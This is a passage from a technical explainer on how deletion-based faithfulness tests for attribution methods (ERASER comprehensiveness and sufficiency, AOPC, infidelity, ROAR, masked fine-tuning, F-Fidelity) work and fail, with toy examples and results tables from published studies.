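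The conflict in the toy example disappears if the evaluator ranks words by the absolute value of their scores. The Shapley ranking is then "not" (0.45), "good" (0.05), "film" (0), the same as the leave-one-out ranking. Sarpong and Commey describe deletion tests as removing features by magnitude, but in other work the evaluator removes those with the highest signed scores. Researchers who report a deletion test need to state which ranking they used.

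### The other settings

Several more choices affect the numbers.

Software can miss a large effect if it compares the probabilities of different classes before and after deletion. Without "not", Model A predicts "positive" with a probability of 0.9. Comparing the highest probabilities before and after therefore gives a drop of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, although the probability of the original class fell by 0.8. Some studies track the correct answer instead of the model's own. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which tests language models such as Llama-3.1 and Qwen3, uses the probability of the correct next token. When the model is wrong, this measures how much the deleted words supported an answer it didn't give.

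**The output measure.** Probabilities work well for a classifier with two classes. The probability of a whole generated answer is the product of its token probabilities and soon becomes tiny, so evaluators add up log-probabilities. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) does this for a fixed target sentence. A change in log-probability depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, so a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 counts as much as one from 0.9 to 0.45.

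A cruder option is to count only the deletions that change the predicted label, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) does. Removing "good" from the toy review would not count, because the model still labels "not film" negative, even though the probability of that label falls by 0.3 to 0.6.

Deleting whole words, rather than the pieces the model splits them into, prevents the model from recognising a word by its remaining pieces. The evaluator then has to combine the pieces' scores into one score for each word, for example by adding them or taking the largest.

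Deletion tests differ in how they remove a token. Zhou and Shah delete the word and close the gap. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) substitutes a mask token, except in GPT-2, which doesn't have one. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* sets the token's embedding to zero. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) averages over every token that could have stood in that position, weighted by the probability the model assigns it there, but uses this method to compute scores rather than to test them. Because these procedures define a word's absence differently, their results are not interchangeable. Some also produce text that was not in the model's training data, which the next section discusses.

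**How much to remove.** For a single rationale, DeYoung and colleagues set k, the number of tokens to remove, to the average length of the human-marked rationales in the same dataset. Human judgment therefore determines how many tokens are removed, but not which ones. For the AOPC, they remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) leaves out the 1% level. In a 16-token text, 1% and 5% are both less than one token, so the result depends on how the software rounds.

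Deletion tests should also remove the same amount of text for every method they compare. Some newer tests delete each token at random, with a probability set by its score, so a method that gives every token a high score removes more text and appears more comprehensive. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* corrects for this by rescaling each method's scores so that the expected amount of text kept is the same for all methods.

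**How to average.** Zhou and Shah's average includes the step before any deletion, where the drop is always 0. This lowers the leave-one-out ranking's comprehensiveness in the toy example from 1.6/3 = 0.533 to 1.6/4 = 0.4. Edin and colleagues compute sufficiency by removing the lowest-scoring tokens first, continuing until the text is empty. This raises the toy sufficiency values from 0.1 and 0.2 to 0.233 and 0.333. Neither change affects which ranking comes first, but a score of 0.4 from one study can't be compared with 0.533 from another if they average differently.

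Papers differ on whether high or low scores are good. Under DeYoung and colleagues' convention, a good explanation has low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness, while the sentence-level study looks for the exact opposite. Carton and colleagues subtract the loss from 1, so that high sufficiency is good, and *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021) also reverses the direction. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) uses "sufficiency" to mean a different quantity, the probability that other inputs with the highlighted property get the same prediction. If the property is "contains the word 'not'", you would measure this by running the model on other reviews with that word, without deleting anything.

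### The original ERASER results

ERASER combines seven existing datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. The texts range from about 16 tokens on average to nearly 5,000:

- Evidence Inference asks what a clinical trial found.
- BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages.
- Movie Reviews asks whether a review is positive or negative.
- FEVER asks whether a text supports or refutes a claim.
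- MultiRC asks whether an answer to a question about a passage is correct.
- CoS-E contains multiple-choice questions that need common sense.
- e-SNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

DeYoung and colleagues trained one classifier per dataset and explained it with attention weights, simple gradients and LIME. The first number in each cell is AOPC comprehensiveness (higher is better) and the second is AOPC sufficiency (lower is better).

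| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | −0.002 / −0.023 | 0.046 / −0.138 | 0.006 / −0.128 | −0.001 / −0.026 |
| BoolQ | 0.010 / 0.022 | 0.024 / 0.031 | 0.028 / −0.154 | 0.000 / 0.005 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.129 / 0.097 | 0.142 / 0.112 | 0.187 / 0.093 | 0.058 / 0.330 |
| FEVER | 0.037 / 0.122 | 0.059 / 0.136 | 0.212 / 0.014 | 0.034 / 0.122 |
| MultiRC | 0.036 / 0.052 | 0.077 / 0.064 | 0.213 / −0.079 | 0.029 / 0.081 |
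| CoS-E | 0.080 / 0.217 | 0.124 / 0.226 | 0.223 / 0.143 | 0.072 / 0.224 |
| e-SNLI | 0.105 / 0.583 | 0.180 / 0.472 | 0.437 / 0.389 | 0.081 / 0.487 |

LIME scores best on every dataset except Evidence Inference. This is some evidence for it, but deletion tests favour methods that, like LIME, work by removing words.

On FEVER, attention's sufficiency of 0.122 is the same as in the random column, and its comprehensiveness is only 0.003 better. On e-SNLI, attention's sufficiency is worse than random. Gradients beat the random control on comprehensiveness on every dataset, but not on sufficiency for BoolQ, FEVER or CoS-E.

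A negative sufficiency means the model was more confident with the rationale alone than with the full text. Several of these values come from Evidence Inference and BoolQ, where the classifiers performed poorly, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) below 0.5. DeYoung and colleagues observe that differences between methods tend to be small for such models.

The film reviews also show that plausibility and faithfulness can differ. Attention agreed best with the words people marked (0.417, against 0.280 for LIME, on a scale up to 1), but LIME did better in both deletion tests.

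These results are now mainly of historical interest because five of the classifiers were built on BERT and two on older word vectors. DeYoung and colleagues presented their measures as a starting point rather than settled practice, but the two definitions have stayed in use longer than the models.

### Why scores from different models don't compare

The highest score any explanation could get depends on the model and the text. LIME scored 0.187 on the film-review classifier and 0.437 on the e-SNLI classifier, but we can't conclude from these scores that it describes the e-SNLI classifier better.

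For Model B, a correct explanation ranks "film" first, which produces three drops of 0.4 and a comprehensiveness of 0.4. For Model A, the ranking "film", "not", "good" gets the same score, even though it is a poor explanation that puts the one irrelevant word first.

Edin and colleagues show the same effect with two linear models of four features, each explained by its own weights, so both explanations are exactly correct. The model with weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 gets a comprehensiveness of 0.75, and the one with weights 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 gets 0.90. The second model scores higher because it relies mostly on one feature, and deleting that feature first causes most of the drop in its output.

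Their remedy is to find the lowest and highest AOPC that any ranking could achieve for that model and text, and to report where the explanation falls between them:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The limits are 0.233 and 0.667 for Model A, and 0.133 and 0.4 for Model B. For Model A, the poor ranking now scores 0.385 and leave-one-out scores 0.692. The correct ranking for Model B scores 1.

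Three words have only six possible rankings, but ten words have more than 3.6 million. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds rankings one word at a time and keeps only the B most promising at each step. For N words, this takes about B · N² runs of the model. With B = 5, a text of 100 words took about a minute for BERT on one A100 graphics processor, and a text of 512 tokens took about ten minutes. B = 5 was enough for most datasets, but a collection of news articles needed B = 1,000. If the search misses the best ranking, the upper limit is too low and the normalised score is too high.

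They tested eight attribution methods on twelve models. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a raw score of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the first but mediocre for the second. The next table shows how much normalisation changed the rankings, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the order stays the same.

| Dataset (longer texts) | Ranking of models, comprehensiveness | Ranking of models, sufficiency | Ranking of methods, comprehensiveness | Ranking of methods, sufficiency |
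|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST2 film reviews | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB film reviews | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News articles | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The normalisation often changed the order of the models considerably, but it mostly preserved the order of the methods for a given model. An evaluator choosing a method for a single model can therefore usually skip it. An evaluator claiming that one model is easier to explain than another needs it, but Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that had made such comparisons with raw scores.

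Carton and colleagues had proposed a correction that needs less computation, only one extra run of the model. They divide the fall in probability after a deletion by the "null difference", which is the fall when the model gets an empty text. This corrects for a model's default answer. Their attack detector, for example, labelled an empty comment as harmless, so even an empty rationale looked sufficient for a harmless comment. For Model A, the null difference is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Removing "not" alone lowers the probability by 0.8, which gives a normalised value of 2, capped at 1. Removing both "not" and "good" lowers it by 0.4, which also gives 1. The two deletions therefore get the same score, even though "good film" is further from the original verdict than an empty text.

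### Infidelity: testing the size of the scores

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend only on how the scores rank the words. Doubling all of Model A's leave-one-out scores to 1.6, 0.6 and 0 would leave both results the same, although no deletion can lower a probability by 1.6. A user who treats the scores as amounts, rather than just a ranking, needs a different test.

Infidelity, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treats the scores as a prediction. For deletions, the predicted fall is the sum of the removed tokens' scores. If D is a set of tokens to remove, chosen at random from a distribution that the evaluator specifies, then:

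infidelity = average over D of ( Σ aᵢ − [s(x) − s(x without D)] )²

The sum runs over the tokens in D, and a lower infidelity is better. The general definition also allows other changes to the input, such as random noise. With single deletions, the correct leave-one-out scores have an infidelity of 0, and the doubled scores have (0.8² + 0.3² + 0²)/3 = 0.243.

The result depends heavily on which deletions the evaluator chooses. For Model A:

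| Deletions tested | Leave-one-out | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Each word on its own | 0 | 0.082 |
| Every non-empty set of words, equally weighted | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| The whole review | 0.49 | 0 |

Leave-one-out overestimates the fall in the output by 0.7 when "not" and "good" are both deleted. Shapley values predict that fall correctly but are off by 0.35 when either word is deleted alone.

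Yeh and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Leave-one-out has the lowest possible infidelity when the evaluator removes one feature at a time, and Shapley values have the lowest when the evaluator removes sets of features and weights them by size in a particular way. If the evaluator only deletes the whole text, any scores with the right total are optimal. For Model A, one optimal list gives 0.4 to "film" and 0 to the other two words. An infidelity score therefore means little unless the reader knows which deletions the evaluator used.

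Infidelity also penalises methods whose scores aren't in the same units as the model's output. Attention weights and gradient norms, for example, aren't estimates of how far the probability will fall when tokens are deleted. A high infidelity shows that a user shouldn't read them as such estimates, but they may still rank the tokens usefully.

### What a good result supports

If deletion tests measure what people want from an explanation, one could skip attribution methods and search directly for the ranking that scores best. Zhou and Shah did this for a RoBERTa model on film reviews, using beam search to maximise comprehensiveness minus sufficiency.

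| Explanation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| Shapley values (SHAP) | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Gradient norm | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Random scores | 0.218 | 0.212 |

The search ranked first on both measures. Zhou and Shah took this as a sign that an explanation could be optimal on both at once. That is possible for many texts but not all, as the toy review shows.

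A ranking tuned to a test may do well only on that test. Zhou and Shah checked for this and found that the search also compared favourably, on average, on several other measures, and was competitive in tests where the important features were known. They recommend wider use of such searches. Their results suggest that the method is useful, but its scores on comprehensiveness and sufficiency aren't independent evidence of faithfulness, because the search optimised for those measures. The same applies to other methods tuned on deletion scores.

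A good score supports a claim about how the model responds to certain removals. In the toy review, deleting "not" lowered Model A's probability of "negative" by 0.8, against an average of 0.367 for deleting a random word. This doesn't mean that "not" accounts for 0.8 of the verdict, since the probability is only 0.4 higher for the full review than for the empty one. Nor does it mean that "good" was unimportant, since most of the effect of "not" depends on that word. For a real dataset, the claim should name the model, the texts, the replacement for deleted tokens and the random control. Even then, when the probability falls, the model may be responding partly to the gaps in the altered text.

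## When deletion produces text the model was never trained on

A deletion test runs the model on texts that nobody would write. Developers train a model on the assumption that its later inputs will resemble its training data. If an input is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in that data, the model's output may be close to arbitrary. When the probability of the original verdict falls after a deletion, the cause may be the loss of evidence the model relied on, or it may only be the strangeness of the remaining text.

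An experiment on photographs shows how large the second effect can be. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) started with a network that classified 76.68% of ordinary photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information, and the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

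The same thing can happen with text. Model B from the earlier sections gives "negative" a probability of 0.9 if "film" is present and 0.5 otherwise. Suppose Model C follows the same rule but was never trained on a text that begins with a mask token, and on such a text it gives "negative" a probability 0.5 lower than the rule does.

| Word replaced by a mask | Fall in Model B's output | Fall in Model C's output |
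|---|---|---|
| not | 0 | 0.5 |
| good | 0 | 0 |
| film | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The two models give the same answer to every complete review, but the test ranks "not" first for Model C only because that word comes first.

A random control corrects for some artefacts of this kind. If a mask lowered the output by an extra 0.3 whichever word it replaced, masking "film" would lower the output by 0.7 and masking a random word would lower it by 0.433 on average. The difference is 0.267, the same as for Model B. But the control can't correct for an artefact that depends on which word is missing, like Model C's.

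*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* adds that a model's response to text unlike its training data depends partly on the random weights it had before training, but people who look at a heat-map expect it to describe what the model learned. The paper therefore argues for tests that keep the text close to the training data.

### How the replacement changes the ranking

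An evaluator who removes part of an input has to either put something in its place or close the gap. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested how much the choice of replacement matters for images. They ran more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs, replaced the pixels each method ranked highest, and measured how quickly the score of the predicted class fell. Their replacements included random noise, a single colour, and the average of the surrounding pixels. The ranking of the methods changed considerably with the replacement used.

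They prove that this happens even with a linear model, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose one feature has weight 1 and value 6, and another has weight 3 and value 1. Setting each to zero changes the output by 6 and 3, so the first feature matters more. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 to each changes the output by 0.5 and 1.5 on average, so the second matters more. Setting a feature to zero changes the output by its weight times its value, which is what gradient times input computes. The effect of the noise depends only on the weight, which is the plain gradient. The best attribution method therefore depends on the replacement, even though both methods describe the model correctly.

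Insertion, the reverse test, starts from a fully replaced image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first. Its rankings were much more stable across 11 replacements. Picard and colleagues think this stability is misleading, because 80% of the insertion score comes from images that are far out of distribution. A method does well if it quickly brings the image back into distribution.

A good replacement should remove information and still leave an image like those the network was trained on. None of the existing replacements that Picard and colleagues tested did both. Many left some information behind, since the network assigned a class with high confidence to an image made only of the replacement. Picard and colleagues propose generating a replacement image for each network, for which the features in the network's second-to-last layer are zero, and report that this improves the trade-off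 between the two goals.

All this evidence comes from images. The same problem probably affects text, because deleting a word, masking it and setting its embedding to zero also differ in how much they remove and how odd the result looks. But the study doesn't show how much the rankings would change for text. An evaluator can check this with little extra work by repeating a deletion test with a second replacement.

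### A wrapper that inflates the scores

If reduced texts look different from ordinary ones, a program can recognise them and answer them differently. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, built such a program to show how easily someone could raise a model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores. It wraps around an existing classifier and works as follows:

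1. A second classifier, the detector, decides whether the input is an ordinary text, only the highlighted words, or a text with the highlighted words removed. In the last two cases it also guesses which class the full text belonged to.
2. The wrapper passes ordinary texts to the original model and returns its answer unchanged.
3. If the input contains only highlighted words, the wrapper gives the guessed class a probability of 1.
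4. If the highlighted words are missing, it gives that class a probability of 0.

Suppose someone wraps Model A and uses an explanation that highlights "film", the one word Model A ignores. The full review still gets 0.9. With a perfect detector, "not good", the text left after deleting "film", gets 0, and "film" alone gets 1. Comprehensiveness rises from 0 to 0.9, and sufficiency, where lower is better, falls from 0.4 to −0.1. No explanation can do better on either measure when the model gives the full review 0.9.

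Hsia and colleagues tried this on five of the ERASER datasets, with BERT as both classifier and detector. Each explanation highlighted the top 10% of tokens, and they used a separate detector for each combination of model and attribution method. The table shows results for two of the datasets, Movies and BoolQ. The paper reverses the sign of sufficiency, so the table restores the usual convention.

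| Explanation | Movies, comprehensiveness | Movies, sufficiency | BoolQ, comprehensiveness | BoolQ, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 → 0.89 | 0.11 → 0.09 | 0.05 → 0.59 | 0.01 → −0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | 0.08 → 0.09 | 0.03 → 0.73 | 0.00 → −0.25 |
| LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | 0.01 → 0.00 | 0.09 → 0.73 | −0.08 → −0.26 |
| Random highlights | 0.01 → 0.65 | 0.06 → −0.12 | 0.01 → 0.65 | 0.06 → −0.12 |

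The classifier's F1 score on ordinary texts stayed at 92.4 on Movies and 58.4 on BoolQ. The figures for random highlights are identical on both datasets, which may be a copying error, but the result doesn't depend on them.

On Movies, comprehensiveness had far more room for improvement than sufficiency. The original model was already 85.8% confident, on average, when it saw only the highlighted words, and it was still 77.7% confident without them. The wrapper cut the second figure to 1.6%. The detectors for Movies were right 85% to 94% of the time, and their errors kept the scores below the maximum.

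Random highlights on the wrapped model scored 0.65, compared with 0.38 for LIME on the original. A high comprehensiveness score can therefore come entirely from how the model treats reduced texts, whatever the explanation highlights. A developer who controls the model and benefits from a high score can produce one, so the developer's own figures are weak evidence unless others can inspect the model. Hsia and colleagues conclude that the two measures are unsuitable as benchmarks, because trying to raise a benchmark score should lead to real improvements.

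The experiment doesn't show that an honest evaluation gives inflated scores. An ordinary classifier contains no detector, and Hsia and colleagues did not measure how much strange input distorts its scores. The experiment also doesn't show that an evaluator who uses these measures to compare several methods on one unaltered model will pick the wrong one.

The random control also reveals much of the inflation. On Movies, the three methods beat random highlights by 0.17 to 0.37 before wrapping, and by 0.17 to 0.24 when both the methods and the random highlights are wrapped. The order of the methods is less robust, since LIME was first and attention last before wrapping, and wrapping reversed their positions.

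### Searching for the highest score

Hsia and colleagues changed the model and left the explanations alone. Zhou and Shah kept the model fixed and used the beam search described in the previous section to look for the word ranking with the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Both papers discuss Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it.

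Zhou and Shah reply that the search is legitimate if the measure defines the goal. The search is also fast enough to be practical. Their widest search took 4.37 seconds per explanation, slightly less than LIME, and their narrowest took 0.38 seconds and beat LIME on both measures.

The argument holds if the goal is to find which deletions change this model's output fastest. The wrapper's scores were misleading about the original model, but the search measures how the actual model responds. Strange input is still a problem for anyone who wants to know how the model processes the complete sentence. Zhou and Shah acknowledge that their deletions may produce out-of-distribution text but do not address the problem.

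They did check for one form of exploitation. The search might rank a word highly because removing it from one particular sentence fragment happens to confuse the model. Such a ranking should score much worse after small changes, so they added random noise to the ranks, with a standard deviation of up to 4 in sentences of about 19 words. The search's scores fell slightly faster than those of other methods on some measures but stayed the best on the two it had optimised. So the high scores don't depend on a few fragments that happen to confuse the model. The check can't detect a model that treats fragments in general differently from sentences, because the noisy rankings produce fragments too.

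### Remove and retrain

The first of the proposed repairs makes the altered inputs familiar by training on them. Hooker and colleagues call it remove and retrain, or ROAR:

1. Train a network and compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10% of pixels with the average colour. Make further versions of the dataset with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
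3. Train new networks from scratch on each version and measure their accuracy on the matching test images.
4. Do the same with randomly chosen pixels. A good attribution method should lower the accuracy more than random choice does.

In an ordinary deletion test, without retraining, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all seemed to find important pixels, because accuracy fell quickly as those pixels were deleted. After retraining, all three did worse than choosing pixels at random on three large image datasets. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine 15 noisy versions of an attribution, did far better than random.

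This takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues compared 18 attribution methods and also ran a version that kept the top pixels instead of removing them. They created 540 modified datasets and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs.

A more basic objection is that the retrained networks are not the one that the attribution explains. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels very probably informed the original network. But the opposite inference fails, as a small example shows. Let z be the quantity that determines the correct label, and let η be random noise. The model sees three features:

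x₁ = z + η

x₂ = z − η

x₃ = η

Suppose the trained model computes x₁ − x₃, which equals z exactly. On its own, x₃ contains no information about z, but this model needs it to cancel the noise. Setting x₃ to zero leaves z + η and makes the predictions less accurate. A model retrained without x₃ can compute (x₁ + x₂)/2, which also equals z, so its accuracy doesn't fall. ROAR would therefore count x₃ as unimportant. This is correct for the data, since z can be computed without x₃, but not for the original model, which relies on it.

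Hooker and colleagues validated ROAR with an artificial test that has a similar structure, in which 16 features share a common noise term and only four contain any signal about the label. Removing the other 12 first made the original model's accuracy fall quickly but did not affect a retrained model's accuracy. They take this as proof that deletion without retraining rewards a completely wrong ranking. However, the original model could have used those 12 features to cancel the shared noise, in which case it did depend on them.

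Retraining can also make a correct explanation of Model B look worthless. Model B learned to rely on "film" because most reviews containing that word were negative. If a developer masks "film" throughout the data and retrains, the new model can learn from "not" and "good" instead, and may even become more accurate.

ROAR scores can also improve for reasons unrelated to the model. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) processed attribution maps without using the model or the data. This can't add information about the model, but it often improved the ROAR score. They trace the improvement to a preference for blurry maps, which they found on three image datasets. Neighbouring pixels tend to carry the same information, so removing scattered pixels leaves more of it in place than removing a solid patch. The two successful methods in the original study seemed to remove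 whole objects, while the others spread their removals more widely, so this preference may explain part of the two methods' advantage. Whether the same bias occurs in text needs to be tested, since neighbouring words are much less interchangeable than neighbouring pixels.

### Recomputing the scores after each removal

Redundancy is a serious problem for ROAR in text. In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." Suppose the model relies on "great" and an attribution correctly ranks that word as important. After the evaluator masks "great" and retrains, the new model can predict the same sentiment from "liked", so accuracy stays high and the correct attribution appears wrong.

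Their recursive version of ROAR masks the top 10% of tokens, retrains the model, and recomputes the attribution before masking the next 10%, and so on. Once "great" is masked, a faithful method should highlight "liked", which is masked in the next round. On the 16-feature data, recursive ROAR reproduced the correct removal order, while ordinary ROAR did not. On a set of medical records with many redundancies, only the recursive version showed that the gradient norm was better than random.

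The summary score is the area between two accuracy curves, one for random masking and one for the attribution method, as a percentage of the largest possible area. Suppose at one point on the curves accuracy is 80% with random masking, 70% with the method's masking, and 50% when every token is masked. The method has achieved (80 − 70)/(80 − 50), or a third, of the possible effect. A negative score means the method did worse than random masking.

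| Dataset | Recurrent network: attention | Recurrent network: gradient norm | Recurrent network: integrated gradients | RoBERTa: gradient norm | RoBERTa: integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST film reviews | 15.7 | 7.6 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 32.9 |
| IMDB film reviews | 29.8 | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 36.5 | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| bAbI-3 reasoning puzzles | 77.7 | 73.0 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

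Integrated gradients are the best of the listed methods for RoBERTa on sentence pairs, but worse than random for the recurrent network on the same data. No method is best across all eight datasets in the study. Madsen and colleagues conclude that evaluators must test the methods on their own task and type of model. They add that integrated gradients take about 50 times as much computation as a single gradient and are rarely worth it.

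Retraining creates another problem because the masks can reveal the label. If an attribution marks "bad" as evidence for negative reviews, the evaluator masks the word in negative reviews but may leave it in positive ones. The retrained model can then learn that a visible "bad" means a positive review. In one case, Madsen and colleagues saw accuracy rise slightly as they masked more text, which this leakage may explain. They argue that leakage can make a method look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful.

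The procedure still requires a lot of computation. Testing nine levels of masking between 10% and 90%, with five random seeds each, takes 45 training runs for every method on every dataset. The evaluator also has to explain every training example in each round, which rules out slow methods such as exact Shapley values.

The recursion strengthens the objection about retrained models. After the first round, the attribution explains a second model, then a third, and the final score describes the whole sequence. Madsen and colleagues accept that their test evaluates an attribution method for a type of model, not for one particular model. That helps someone choosing a method for future classifiers, but a bank can't use the test to find out whether the heat-maps for its existing classifier are accurate.

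### Training the model on masked text from the start

Masked training avoids this objection if the developer releases the same model that the evaluator tests. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem* proposed adding randomly masked copies of the training examples to the training data, so that masked text is no longer out of distribution. This method masked a fixed number of tokens. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended it to any number, because a full deletion test starts with no tokens masked and ends with all of them masked.

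Their method changes only the fine-tuning stage, in which a pretrained language model learns a particular task. Half the examples in each batch stay intact. For each of the others, the method masks a randomly chosen share of the tokens, from 0% to 100%, and keeps the correct label. The model therefore learns to answer as well as it can from the remaining words.

They applied this to RoBERTa on 16 datasets and found no overall loss of performance on ordinary text. Training took up to about twice as many passes through the data, and the larger model sometimes failed to train properly on two sets of artificial reasoning puzzles. The benefit was clearest when they masked all the text. A normally fine-tuned model then did worse than always naming the most common class. The model trained on masked text did about as well as that rule, which is roughly the best one can expect with no words to read.

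This step also lets an evaluator check whether the inputs are in distribution. Madsen and colleagues recorded the model's internal activations on randomly masked validation texts, then tested whether its activations on the deletion test's texts were unusual compared with these. They often were after normal fine-tuning but rarely were after masked training, although a few datasets failed the check when every token was masked. Passing the check doesn't prove that the texts are in distribution, because it may miss a difference.

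Measuring faithfulness then requires no further training. The evaluator masks the highest-scoring tokens in steps, recomputes the scores after each step, and compares the model's performance with its performance under random masking. The next table gives the average gap on SST2 in percentage points. Higher values mean a more effective ranking. "Absolute" means the evaluator ignored the signs of the scores.

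| Method | Signed scores | Absolute scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | – | 12.2 |
| Gradient times input | −3.7 | 7.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.8 | 13.7 |
| Leave-one-out | 51.6 | 16.6 |
| Beam search | 56.4 | – |

The signed versions of leave-one-out and integrated gradients have an advantage because they can remove the words that support a prediction and keep those that oppose it, which pushes the model towards the wrong label. Beam search and leave-one-out also mask words, as the test does, so their lead is not surprising. Madsen and colleagues argue that masked training makes these two methods more faithful, because masked text is no longer outside the model's training data. They could not test this directly because, by their own argument, the same measurement would be invalid on a normally trained model.

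Masked training probably changes what the model relies on. In the toy data, a model that sometimes sees "film" masked has to learn from "not" and "good" as well, and may use them even when "film" is present. This doesn't matter if the developer releases the model trained on masked text. But if a company already has a classifier in use, fine-tuning it again on masked text creates a new classifier, and the test results apply to that one, not the one in use.

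The method also requires a model that was pretrained with a mask token, as RoBERTa was. Chatbots generally predict the next token and have no mask token, so evaluators need other ways to weaken a text generator's input.

### Testing on a copy

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) applies masked training to a copy of the model, fine-tuning it on inputs with up to a fixed fraction β of their parts randomly removed. The evaluator then removes random selections of the highlighted parts, staying within the same limit, and measures how often the copy still gives the correct label, averaged over many draws. If a text has 20 tokens and β is 0.1, the evaluator removes at most two tokens at a time, even if the explanation highlights ten.

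The same copy of the model can be used to test every attribution method, because the random masks don't depend on any explanation. F-Fidelity therefore takes much less compute than ROAR, and its masks don't leak the label during training.

To check the test itself, Zheng and colleagues needed explanations whose correct order they knew. They took an explanation they considered good and made worse and worse versions by adding more random noise each time. A valid test should rank the versions by the amount of noise. In the table, −1 is a perfect result and +1 means the test ranked the versions in exactly the wrong order.

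| Test | Images, SmoothGrad-Squared | Images, GradCAM | SST2 text, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | −0.68 | 0.81 | −1.00 |
| ROAR | −0.66 | 0.99 | not tested |
| Partial random removal, no fine-tuning | −1.00 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | −1.00 | −0.60 | −1.00 |

The image results come from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. For GradCAM, ROAR almost always ranked the noisier maps above the cleaner ones. F-Fidelity did best, though not perfectly. On text, all the tests gave the right order. Zheng and colleagues recommend the simpler measures for models that stay accurate when words are missing. To check whether a model does, they suggest masking increasing shares of the input and measuring how quickly accuracy falls.

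This result does not necessarily contradict the finding that RoBERTa did worse than a trivial rule on fully masked text, because the two studies tested different things. Zheng and colleagues compared six versions of the same explanation, separated by large steps of added noise, and the text results in the table come from a recurrent network. Strange input that affects all six versions alike would not change their ranking. Telling two good attribution methods apart is harder, and so is deciding whether a single score is high. Their check also depends on the original explanation being good, which nobody had established independently.

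The objection to retrained models also applies to F-Fidelity, but less strongly, because the copy starts from the original weights and may stay close to them. An evaluator can measure how often the copy and the original model agree on ordinary texts, but two classifiers can agree on a text for different reasons, as models A and B do.

Using a different model to judge explanations can go wrong, as Hsia and colleagues showed with EVAL-X. This measure uses a separate evaluator, trained on randomly masked texts, and tests how often it can recover the correct label from the highlighted words alone. They got high scores with a slightly more elaborate version of the word-list program, which looked up the model's prediction and then highlighted the words in the review that were most typical of that class in the training data. With ten highlighted words per film review, the evaluator was right 83.7%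 of the time, and with 100 words it almost matched the original model's 92.5%. The evaluator did well because it had learned to use the good evidence in the highlighted words, and its score didn't depend on whether the original model had used the same words.

| Repair | Extra training | Model that the test examines |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | New models for every method and level of removal | New models |
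| Recursive ROAR | The same, in sequence | A chain of new models |
| Masked fine-tuning | One run, up to about twice as long | The released model, if the developer planned for it |
| F-Fidelity | One fine-tuned copy | The copy |

### Agreement and validity

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which the company Guide Labs published in August 2026, makes training on altered inputs part of the definition of faithfulness. The paper's two conditions, introduced in the first section, are agreement (the scores predict the effects of the interventions) and validity (training has prepared the model for the altered inputs).

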